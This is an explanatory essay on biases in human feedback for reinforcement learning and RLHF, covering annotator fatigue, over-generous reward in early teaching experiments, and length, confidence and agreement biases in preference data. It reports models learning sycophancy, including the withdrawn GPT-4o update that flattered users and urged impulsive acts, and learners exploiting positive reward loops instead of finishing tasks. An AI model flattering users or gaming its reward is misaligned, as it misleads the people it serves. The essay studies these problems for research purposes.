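*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had a longer rating task. Seven English and psychology students read 60 pairs of short stories of about 500 words each and answered six questions about every pair. The median time was 5.2 minutes a pair, or about five hours of work, and the students had a week to do it. The researchers plotted how long each student spent on successive pairs to look for signs of fatigue, and judged the pace to be stable.

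The fastest student took a median of 108 seconds per pair, which meant reading more than 550 words a minute even if answering the questions took no time. The researchers kept this student's answers. The student was a professional reader whose pace had stayed steady, and leaving the answers out changed the overall preference rates by less than two percentage points. Leaving out some of the slower students changed the rates by up to four points.

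These are sensible reasons for keeping someone's data, but a person can keep a steady pace while their judgment gets worse. In the Setswana study, agreement fell most sharply after the students' speed had levelled off. The story readers' own reports are a bit more worrying than their timings. Three of the seven said they had felt fatigue. One of them thought it would have changed their answers, and the other two said "maybe". The seven agreed with one another hardly more than chance would predict, so a modest loss of care would have been very hard to detect.

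Commercial annotators do a lot more than this. About 40 contractors ranked answers to tens of thousands of prompts for InstructGPT, so each must have done several hundred rankings on average. It is less clear what an ordinary working day looks like on a current project. Public reporting on data work describes low pay, precarious contracts, high volumes and limited support, according to a summary by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. But they found much less evidence about psychological strain among people who compare a model's answers than among people who moderate content or label it for safety.

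### Coin flips and shared drift

If annotators get worse over a day, the damage depends on the kind of mistakes they make. Suppose that 70 per cent of alert annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and that late in the day a fifth of all labels are coin flips. A's share then falls to 66 per cent. The gap between the two answers' fitted Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66, but A is still ahead. The developer can make up for the lost precision by collecting more labels. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time covers this sort of error reasonably well.

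Now suppose that tired annotators pick the shorter answer because it is quicker to check, so their errors all favour shorter answers. If 52 per cent of alert annotators prefer the longer answer, but a tenth of the labels come from tired annotators who always choose the shorter one, the longer answer's share drops to 47 per cent. Collecting ten times as many labels would only make the developer more confident in the wrong result. Something like this may have happened with the copied sentences in OpenAI's 2019 summarisation project.

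Quality checks based on agreement between annotators are good at finding someone who rates at random, but not at finding a shortcut that everyone has taken. Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same annotators has the same weakness.

Random ratings can also do harm if they are concentrated on the same questions. When every annotator sees the questions in the same order, the last ones are always answered by tired people. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues warn that this puts the later items at a systematic disadvantage. The reward model would underestimate the differences between good and bad answers to those questions. Shuffling the questions for each annotator is an easy way to prevent this.

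### The "rater state" hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that annotators' ratings can drift together as their "state" changes, meaning their current emotions, attention and capacity to regulate them under the conditions of the job. They suggest that people under prolonged strain, for instance from reading about abuse or self-harm, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. A model trained on these preferences would then learn to give such answers, particularly to users in distress.

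The strain might come from the comparisons, or annotators might bring it from safety work for the same vendor. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say this is a hypothesis. They have no direct evidence that RLHF annotators have changed in this way, or that such a change has affected any model.

What they offer is a calculation of how much a small shift could matter. Say that a fifth of the labels come from strained annotators, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the comforting answer. Averaged over all the labels, the shift is 3 points. For two answers that people would otherwise choose equally often, the probability moves from 0.50 to 0.53. If the reward model fits these choices exactly, the difference between the two scores moves from zero to

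$$\ln \frac{0.53}{0.47} \approx 0.12$$

That is a very small shift for one pair of answers, but if it recurs across thousands of conversations about grief or loneliness, the reward model will consistently score comforting answers higher, and reinforcement learning can magnify the effect. In theory, ideal training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by $e^{0.12/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The odds rise by 13 per cent when $\tau$ is 1 and more than triple when it is 0.1. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, so the actual change could be quite different.

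Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also work out what happens when annotators share their working conditions. Take 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, each group with the same vendor and schedule, and let each person give one label. Assume a correlation of 0.1 between the labels of people in the same group. A standard formula from survey statistics then says to divide the sample by

$$1 + (200 - 1) \times 0.1 = 20.9$$

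The 1,000 annotators therefore provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

The average shift is 3 points whether or not the annotators are correlated, but correlation makes it harder to detect. With 1,000 independent labels, the standard error of a proportion near one half is about 1.6 points, so a 3-point shift might just be noticeable. With 48, the standard error is about 7 points, and the shift can't be distinguished from sampling noise.

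All of these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has directly measured the correlation between RLHF annotators, and the share of strained annotators and the size of their shift are equally uncertain. A fifth of annotators shifting by 15 points seems high. If a tenth shifted by 10 points, the average would move by only 1 point.

A chatbot could also become comforting for many other reasons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that a company may want one that is. Their planned pilot study would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model, to see whether their measures of comforting language are reliable. It wouldn't test whether strain on annotators causes such language. Their most direct prediction is that annotators' preference for validating answers grows with the time they have spent on distressing material, but only companies have the data needed to test this.

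For now, annotator fatigue doesn't count as a rediscovery. Isbell and colleagues had documented changes in feedback by 2000, but mostly in how often people chose to respond. A decline in the quality of preference labels over a working day would be a different problem, and there is still no direct evidence that it happens in the pipelines that train language models.

### Data that would settle it

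Looking for a decline requires fairly ordinary records: who gave each label and when, how long they had been working, when they took breaks, what they had been reading, and which model had written the answers. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the preference datasets that outsiders can analyse often have timestamps and sometimes identify the annotator, but usually contain nothing about workload, breaks or earlier material. An analysis would also have to allow for changes in topic and instructions, because an annotator who gets harder questions in the afternoon will look worse then even if they aren't tired.

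A developer could get a cleaner answer by inserting comparisons on which experts have already settled the right answer at random points in the working day. Some annotators would then see a given pair when they are fresh, and others would see it after six hours. Putting the decisive error in the last paragraph of some pairs would test whether people stop reading sooner as the day goes on. Showing one person the same pair twice would also help, though people may remember what they chose.

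A developer would need about 4,350 independent labels from the start of the day and as many from the end to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 53 per cent. A large laboratory could manage that, but it would need more labels, possibly many more, if annotators' labels were correlated.

To find the cause of a difference between morning and afternoon, someone would still have to assign breaks or shorter shifts at random. If accuracy recovers after a break, the annotators were probably tired, and more breaks would improve the data. If it doesn't recover and a whole group has moved in the same direction, the group's standards have more likely changed, and the developer would do better to review the instructions with them.

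## Do people reward good behaviour, or do they encourage and steer the learner?

In reinforcement learning, a reward evaluates what the learner has just done. When people give the rewards, they also use them to encourage the learner and to show it what to do next. These findings come from studies with simulated robots and virtual dogs, and it isn't obvious how much they apply to someone choosing between two chatbot answers.

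### Sophie's Kitchen

The classic evidence comes from sessions run by Thomaz and colleagues, in which 18 people taught Sophie to bake a cake. Her kitchen held flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. She could turn, pick things up, put them down or use one thing on another. She had to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had roughly 10,000 possible states, and some of them, such as having the eggs in the oven, meant she had to start again.

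The instructions told participants that their positive and negative messages were feedback and that they couldn't tell Sophie what to do. But they could click on an object to show that a message was about it. All but one taught her the task.

On average, 69.8 per cent of a participant's rewards were positive. Sophie's improvement could have explained this, so Thomaz and colleagues looked at the first quarter of each session, when she was still making many mistakes. Most participants were already giving more positive rewards than negative ones. Knox and Stone (2015) give the number as 16 of the 18 in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

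Some participants said in interviews that they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Others may have felt bad about punishing her. Thomaz and colleagues also suggested that people may have stopped criticising Sophie because she didn't visibly react to negative messages, so they thought criticism didn't work. They planned to have her undo her last action when someone criticised it, to see whether the balance of positive and negative feedback changed.

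The evidence for steering comes from the rewards people gave by clicking on objects. If people were judging what Sophie had just done, these rewards should have been about the last object she used, but for eight participants, fewer than half were. The researchers also looked at what people did when Sophie faced the shelf and the bowl or tray on it was still empty. She had done nothing with it that deserved praise, yet 15 of the 18 participants rewarded it, presumably to get her to pick it up.

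A button for pointing at objects encourages people to point, so this result may be weak evidence of how often people steer with an ordinary reward. Some participants also said they hadn't understood what the object rewards meant to Sophie. But people do seem to like steering when they can. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bignold, Cruz and colleagues asked ten people to judge a learner's actions and another ten to recommend its next action. Those who recommended actions gave more accurate advice and kept helping for longer.

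The positive bias has turned up repeatedly since. Knox and Stone reexamined records from 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these, 45 had given more positive reward than negative, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris players gave more positive reward even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm trying to move a soft toy. Half of the recordings showed clear failures, but the average ratio of positive to negative feedback was 1.71 when the robot had a plain face and 2.65 when it had a cute one with big eyes. With so few people, the difference between the faces could be chance (p = 0.061). Some participants encouraged the robot out loud or said that it "is trying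 his best", although they were watching recordings and could not affect what it did.

### Going round in circles

Too much praise is harmless for some learners, but it can cause problems for those that add up all expected future reward. These learners use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At 0.99, a reward one step later counts for 99 per cent of its value, and a reward two steps later for about 98 per cent.

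Suppose a trainer is teaching a robot to walk to a door, and gives an average reward of 0.4 per step, including on a path that leads back to where it started. The robot can go round that loop forever, which is worth

$$0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{0.4}{1 - 0.99} = 40$$

If it walks to the door in ten steps and the session ends there, it collects only

$$0.4 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{10}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 3.8$$

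A robot that maximises reward will therefore never go through the door. The trainer could try to fix this with a big reward at the end, but it would have to be 40, a hundred times the average reward per step, because the robot gives up that much by finishing.

A robot that gives less weight to future rewards loses much less by leaving the loop. At 0.75, the discount factor in Sophie's algorithm, the loop is worth 1.6 and the ten steps about 1.5, so even a modest bonus at the door would be enough to make the robot go there. At 0, the robot considers only the reward for its next move. Knox and Stone noticed that nearly all earlier projects, including Cobot at 0.7, had used unusually low discount factors for human rewards, and apparently no one had remarked on the pattern.

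They called the looping the "positive circuits" problem and tested it in two ways. First they took 19 models of human reward, each learned from a person who had trained the hill-climbing car, and had a new learner maximise the reward each model predicted. All 19 models produced the worst possible performance with a discount factor of 1, and 18 did with 0.99. The failing learners collected more predicted reward than the successful ones, and all five that the researchers watched were going round in circles.

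Those trainers had been teaching a learner that looked only at immediate reward, and might have behaved differently with a far-sighted one. In the second test, therefore, 42 people recruited online each trained a robot on a grid with one of five discount factors. Success fell steadily as the factor rose. As Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, report, 35 of the 42 trainers had created at least one loop with a net positive reward. (Their later article puts the share slightly higher, at 86.6 per cent instead of 83.3.)

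The trainers adapted. At discount factors of 0.99 and above, most of them gave more negative reward than positive, which nobody had reported before, and one trainer in the 0.9 group remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. This often wasn't enough, because they had to remove every rewarding loop from the maze, which is an odd task for someone who only wants to praise good behaviour.

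Making the learner short-sighted solves the problem, but the learner then knows only which move to make on each square, not where the goal is. The trainer has to micromanage, and the robot gets stuck if someone blocks its usual route. Knox and Stone found a better solution for their grid: they sent the robot back to the start whenever it reached the goal and kept counting the reward that followed. Reaching the goal then no longer ended the reward, and robots did well at every discount factor below 1. This worked less well for learners that mostly updated their estimates for nearby squares, apparently because of the positive bias again.

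### Rewards as messages

The looping robot treats its trainer's rewards as something to collect. A child who gets a sticker for using the toilet might instead infer that using the toilet was the right thing to do. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach.

The researchers had 39 people train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without going through the garden. Each of 24 dogs made a single move, and the trainer responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Together the moves covered the whole map, so the researchers could add up the responses a dog would get on any route. One six-step route followed the path and then returned to its start through the garden. The responses to those steps added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of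 the 39 trainers, so a dog that cared only about treats would keep repeating the loop.

The trainers seem to have believed that dogs think ahead and value later praise, since 92 per cent of them said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to getting nothing at all. But they seem to have ignored this when they gave feedback.

Trainers also differed in what they rewarded. Seventeen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, much as the communication theory predicts. Another 17 rewarded a dog just for being on the path, even if it was walking away from the house. Only one of the 39 gave feedback that would suit a learner trying to maximise its reward.

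In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight game days. The dog improved according to a script, and on the last day it walked the lap through the garden. The total reward for the lap was still positive on average, at +0.67, but only 24 of the 37 people gave a positive total. Rewards for correct steps shrank as the dog improved, as though people were weaning it off them. The idea that a reward just means "correct" doesn't explain this decline, because a correct step is as correct on the seventh day as on the third.

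Ho, Cushman and colleagues later ran a larger set of experiments, some with algorithms that learned from the feedback, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. They again found that people were strongly biased towards using feedback to communicate. They also point out that the two theories make the same prediction when the learner has only one choice to make, such as which lever to press, a limitation that matters a great deal for language models.

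### The same step, praised and scolded

The weaning suggests that people judge a step against what they expect from the learner. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by telling trainers that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal without crossing some green squares. The bad dog walked straight through the green, the alright dog took a detour and the good dog took the shortest permitted route.

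Each trainer saw the dog behave as described for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the detour, so all the trainers were judging the same behaviour. On a scale from −50 to 50, trainers who had been watching a bad dog gave the first step of the detour an average of +9.8. Those who had been watching an alright dog gave it −18.3, and those who had been watching a good dog gave it −10.8.

That makes policy-dependent feedback a problem for any algorithm that relies on one fixed score for each action. The results don't fully fit the idea that people were simply marking the dog against its past performance, because the difference between the alright and good dogs' scores was small enough to be chance. The good dog should have received the harshest score, since only it had got worse. Trainers may have been reacting to a lack of improvement as much as to a decline.

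MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people's feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls an advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of what the learner usually does:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then carrying on as usual, and $V(s)$ is the value of carrying on as usual from the start. If crossing the green is worth 0, the detour 5 and the shortest route 10, then the detour has an advantage of +5 for a dog that usually crosses the green and −5 for one that usually takes the shortest route. Once the dog always takes the shortest route, the advantage of doing so is zero, so praise also fades.

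Their algorithm, COACH, treats feedback this way. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER, which treats feedback as a fixed score, learned some of them, but praise could make it unlearn a behaviour. In one demonstration, the trainer had given many quick rewards for staying still near a ball. A single later reward for the same behaviour lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying, and the robot drove off.

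This result comes from one robot and one expert trainer who knew what the algorithm needed, so it doesn't show that ordinary users would do as well. But the experiment with the dogs involved ordinary people, and it shows clearly enough that the same behaviour can get praise or punishment depending on what came before.

### What a comparison cancels

Preference labels get rid of much of this. Suppose an annotator is generous, and adds a bonus $c$ to the score of every answer. In the Bradley-Terry model, the bonus cancels:

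$$(r_A + c) - (r_B + c) = r_A - r_B$$

The same thing happens if the annotator gets stricter as the model improves, because that only makes $c$ negative. In MacGlashan's terms, two answers to one prompt have the same $V(s)$, so subtracting one advantage from the other leaves only the difference in $Q$.

Pairwise choice therefore removes the simplest form of the positive bias, which also removes a simple kind of policy dependence, although developers didn't adopt pairwise choice for that reason.

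The constant can still cause trouble later for a learner that acts step by step. Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward for each step of a robot's or game-player's behaviour, and added these up to score a clip. If two clips are equally long, adding 0.4 to every step doesn't affect the choice between them. But if an endless loop has an average reward of zero, the same addition raises its value from 0 to 40. The developer can't work out from the human choices which value is right. Christiano and colleagues noted that comparisons leave the constant undetermined, and shifted the rewards to average zero, which they presented as ordinary preprocessing.

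A chatbot trained in the InstructGPT style doesn't have this problem, because the reward model scores each complete answer once. The chatbot can't collect reward repeatedly by going round a loop, and a constant bonus raises every answer's score by the same amount, even with the penalty for drifting from the starting model. This is close to the case of pressing a single lever, where it makes no difference whether rewards are treated as messages or as incentives. The problem would return if people scored every step of a long task separately and gave mostly positive scores, because the model would then get more total reward by taking longer.

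Generosity doesn't cancel out when it differs between the two answers. If an annotator adds 1 to A for its friendly tone and nothing to B, the reward model learns to score friendly answers higher. This is why research on sycophancy in preference data is separate from the praise that Sophie received. In principle, annotators could also steer the learner, for example by choosing a wrong answer with a sensible method over a right answer with a silly one to encourage the method. The preference label would look the same as an ordinary judgment of quality.

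### Thumbs up

With ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, users again rate a single answer, usually with no alternative beside it.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

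OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company thought that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI had said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

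A new signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on users' votes. The flattering answer loses by 0.22 if the votes have a weight of 10 per cent, but wins by 0.10 if they have a weight of 50 per cent. OpenAI's account doesn't include the real weights, and the votes were only one of several changes.

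The harm OpenAI describes comes from people being more generous to some answers than to others, so it may not be the same as the positive bias in Sophie's Kitchen. If all users were equally generous about every answer, every score would rise by the same amount, which would do no harm even if users rated answers one at a time. Asking users to compare two answers wouldn't necessarily have prevented the harm, because someone who likes agreeable answers can also choose the more agreeable of the two.

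Unpaired votes have the extra weakness that most people can abstain. Suppose 1,000 people see a plain answer, another 1,000 see a warm one, and 800 in each group are satisfied. If a tenth of the dissatisfied people press thumbs-down, each answer gets 20 negative votes. If 5 per cent of the satisfied people press thumbs-up for the plain answer, it gets 40 positive votes and an approval rate of 67 per cent. If 10 per cent do so for the warm answer, as a way of saying thank you, it gets 80 positive votes and an approval rate of 80 per cent, even though both answers satisfied the same number of people.

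These numbers are invented, and OpenAI doesn't give the ratio of positive to negative votes or say how it turned the votes into a reward. It says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but makes no similar claim about a thumbs-up, which could mean that the answer was correct, that the user enjoyed it, or just "thanks". Unlike the users casting these votes, Ho and colleagues' trainers knew which task they were supposed to teach.

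The update also passed tests that relied on similar opinions. In small trials before the release, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The GPT-4o update is a poor example of a rediscovery. OpenAI learned from it that approval isn't the same as good behaviour, which was already clear to anyone who had watched people train Sophie. But Sophie's teachers were too generous to a learner that was doing badly, whereas ChatGPT's users seem to have been rewarding something they liked.

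### A lesson that did carry over

At least one researcher, W. Bradley Knox, brought the older work directly into the study of preferences. He and Peter Stone had earlier identified the positive circuits problem. Their 2022 paper with Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and others, *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, questioned the usual assumption that people compare two clips by adding up the reward in each. It proposed that people instead compare regret, meaning how far the behaviour in each clip falls short of the best the learner could have done.

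A robot is ten steps from its goal and loses 1 point for every step. In one clip it takes three steps towards the goal, and in another it takes three steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the usual model predicts that people will choose between them at random. Under the regret model, the first clip has a regret of 0, because the robot wasted no steps. The second has a regret of 6, three for the wasted steps and three for the steps needed to get back. Putting that difference into the same logistic formula gives a 99.8 per cent chance that people prefer the first clip, which seems much closer to how people choose.

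Knox and his co-authors collected human preferences in a simple grid-based driving task and found that the regret model predicted them better. It also led to reward functions that produced behaviour better matched to people's interests. The regret model might help explain why Christiano and colleagues' contractors rewarded progress towards passing another car in Enduro, although the 2022 paper doesn't settle that.

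*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), a follow-up by Knox and others, examined what happens when people judge by regret but the developer assumes they are adding up reward. The developer then learns something close to an advantage function and uses it as a reward. This often works tolerably well if the developer avoids one pitfall, but it's simpler to pick the action with the highest advantage at each step, which is roughly the short-sighted approach that TAMER had used with human rewards. In another follow-up, *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), Joey Hejna, Knox and others used the regret model to train a learner directly from preferences, without fitting a reward function first.

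The regret model and the ordinary model make the same predictions when people compare two complete answers to one prompt. Both answers are measured against the same best possible answer, so its value cancels, just as the generous annotator's bonus did. The choice of model should matter more when people compare stretches of behaviour that start in different places or stop before the task is finished.

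### Do standards rise with the models?

If annotators behave like the dog trainers, they should become harder to please as models improve. Something like this happened when Ziegler and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 10 and the scores drifted as the model's output changed. Asking annotators to compare two answers protects against a change that affects both equally, but not against a change in what annotators care about.

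Suppose answer A gets 3 points for fluency and 1 for accuracy, and answer B gets 1 for fluency and 2.5 for accuracy. An annotator who weighs fluency and accuracy equally prefers A, by 4 points to 3.5. A few years later, when every model is fluent, the same annotator counts accuracy double and prefers B, by 6 points to 5. Training a reward model on both sets of labels would treat the reversal as noise, although the annotator was consistent each time.

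Anthropic's crowdworkers, who received a new version of the model roughly every week, would be a better place to look for such a shift than InstructGPT, where Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors little opportunity to watch a learner improve. Stiennon and colleagues' check for drift is somewhat reassuring, but it covers a single summarisation project and provides little evidence about whether someone who has spent years with better and better chatbots still wants the same things from them.

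Asking new annotators to judge old pairs of answers wouldn't fully settle the question either, because anyone hired today has probably used much better chatbots than the annotators of 2022 had. A developer could instead repeat MacGlashan's experiment with chatbot answers in place of dogs. One group would compare weak answers for an hour while another compared strong ones, and then both would rate the answers in the same middling pairs and choose between them. If the groups' ratings differed but their choices matched, the shift in standards would be harmless, because it would cancel out in comparisons. If their choices also differed, then before combining the labels the developer would need to know which models' answers each annotator had seen.

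## Which biases in language-model feedback did the earlier work not foresee?

People who judge language models read answers that vary in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. Research on Sophie and the virtual dogs did little to show how this would affect their choices. The learners in the early teaching experiments baked cakes, walked through mazes or sorted pixels, and none of them could write a persuasive paragraph. Having people compare two answers cancels the effect of a rater's general generosity, but it doesn't cancel these biases.

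### Longer answers

By 2023 several RLHF projects had noticed that training made answers longer, but they mostly attributed this to the reinforcement learning algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that length explained much of the apparent improvement. They trained a model on human preferences between answers to general questions, and its average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. They then sorted the answers into groups of similar length and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. Only 2 per cent of the total gain remained, and the rest came from longer answers. The remaining gain was 53 per cent on a dataset with preferences from upvotes and 27 per cent on one with preferences from a language model.

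Next they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded an answer only for being close to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent after training with the ordinary reward model. The annotators were language models and may be biased towards long answers. That bias can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48 per cent of the time.

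The human labels favoured longer answers only slightly. The reward model exaggerated this preference, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72. Balancing the labels by length removed the correlation but also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. The model seems to have learned little about these answers besides their length. Some preference for length is reasonable, since a longer answer may contain more useful information.

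### Confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told several models to answer either authoritatively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked 300 of them more carefully. The crowdworkers missed errors overall, but missed more in the authoritative answers. They also reported more errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers.

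Hosking and colleagues found that answers that seemed more assertive got higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that assertiveness raises ratings. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

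First impressions seem to have influenced how the crowdworkers judged details. To check their attention, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer a model had written for a different question. The crowdworkers marked these answers as less factual, even though they were told to judge facts independently of the question.

### Agreeable answers

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 made sycophancy famous, but Ajeya Cotra had already suggested in a 2021 blog post that human feedback might cause it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for evidence of this in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and used the results to predict which answer the annotators had picked. Matching the user's beliefs was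 consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators also favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions. For each one, crowdworkers chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with it and an answer that explained why it was wrong. They usually preferred the explanation, but less reliably when the misconception was more plausible. The crowdworkers couldn't look anything up, and they didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so they had no pride at stake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the explanation for 45 per cent of the hardest misconceptions. When the alternative was a correction without an explanation, it scored the sycophantic answer higher for 95 per cent of all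 the misconceptions.

Agreeing with people is fine when they are right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer endorsed them. In Anthropic's data, annotators preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' answers. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a project on diverse values in which annotators in five countries compared answers.

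The gap was often largest when the user was right. But for mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. These figures may differ because people who vote for whichever answer they like judge differently from people who take part in a study of values, though the three datasets also contain different questions and models.

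Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that annotators like flattery and so teach models to flatter. They also found other sources of sycophancy. Giving a model a user profile just before the question, for example, raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Still, they point out that a model rewarded for agreeing with valid claims could learn to agree in general.

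### How training magnifies a small preference

Training can magnify a weak preference for agreement, much as it could magnify the small shift towards comforting answers in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's calculation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Suppose a user holds a false belief, and each possible answer either agrees with the user or corrects them. Suppose also that every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correction, which is the gap the Bradley-Terry model gives if annotators prefer agreement 62 per cent of the time. By the same formula as before, ideal training multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.5/\tau}$. With the drift penalty $\tau$ at 0.5, a model that used to agree 20 per cent of the time will agree 40 per cent of the time, while one that used to agree 1 per cent of the time will agree only 2.7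 per cent of the time. But with $\tau$ at 0.1, the second model would agree 60 per cent of the time.

In practice, agreeing answers and corrections each receive a range of scores. When training optimizes only weakly for the score, agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average. With stronger optimization, a few sycophantic answers with very high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average.

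The average score depends on the annotators in a slightly odd way. If the reward model can fit their choices exactly, the average gap between agreeing answers and corrections is the average of

$$\ln \frac{P}{1-P}$$

over all such pairs, where $P$ is the chance that annotators prefer the agreeing answer. Say one agreeing answer competes with ten corrections. It beats nine of them 60 per cent of the time and the tenth, which is excellent, only 1 per cent of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but the average gap is about −0.09, so gentle training will make the model slightly less sycophantic. A headline figure for how often annotators prefer agreement is therefore not enough to predict what training will do.

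Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score sycophantic answers higher, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic, and the effect grew with the number of answers. On the other questions, it made the model less sycophantic.

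One proposed fix is to subtract a penalty from the score whenever the model agrees with a user's false belief. In the simple example, the right penalty is 0.5, which equals the unfair advantage such answers receive. Applying the penalty requires detecting both that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees, and a model in training may find answers that fool the detector.

They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because someone who shares a misconception will like an answer that repeats it. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged replies in their own conversations, while OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to customers' prompts. A developer could easily test the conjecture by randomising who judges which prompts. Comparing the two companies' datasets wouldn't be a fair test, because they differ in many other ways.

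### What doctors prefer

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preferred, Not Safer* that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to which medical advice is safe, even though clinicians know more about medicine than crowdworkers do. At least 736 clinicians made 26,804 choices between answers from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also rated the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. Among 5,168 comparisons with the necessary ratings, the chosen answer was no better than the rejected one on harmlessness 46 per cent of the time, and no better on accuracy 39 per cent of the time.

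Most of those cases were ties, though. The chosen answer was worse on harmlessness in only 4.0 per cent of comparisons and worse on accuracy in 2.1 per cent. Excluding ties, clinicians chose the less harmful answer 93 per cent of the time and the more accurate one 97 per cent of the time, so the paper's title seems too strong. These figures may overstate how well the clinicians chose, because the same person chose the answer and gave the ratings, and someone who likes an answer may rate it highly on everything.

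The other evidence in the paper is also mixed. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues call the first three surface features, but completeness matters in medical advice. The model that clinicians preferred most had a harmful-answer rate of 18.0 per cent, compared with 7.2 per cent for the runner-up, but the models didn't all answer the same cases. Chosen answers tended to be longer, and about half the ratings of long answers marked them as harmful, compared with 23 per cent for short ones. Harder cases may have made answers both longer and more likely to be harmful.

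The ties may be the more important result for anyone training a model. When two answers are equally safe or equally dangerous, the clinician still picks one, and the preference label doesn't record that the choice was based on something other than safety.

### Fifty people and 200 swapped choices

All of this assumes that annotators have preferences to begin with. In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the swap, an effect that became known as choice blindness.

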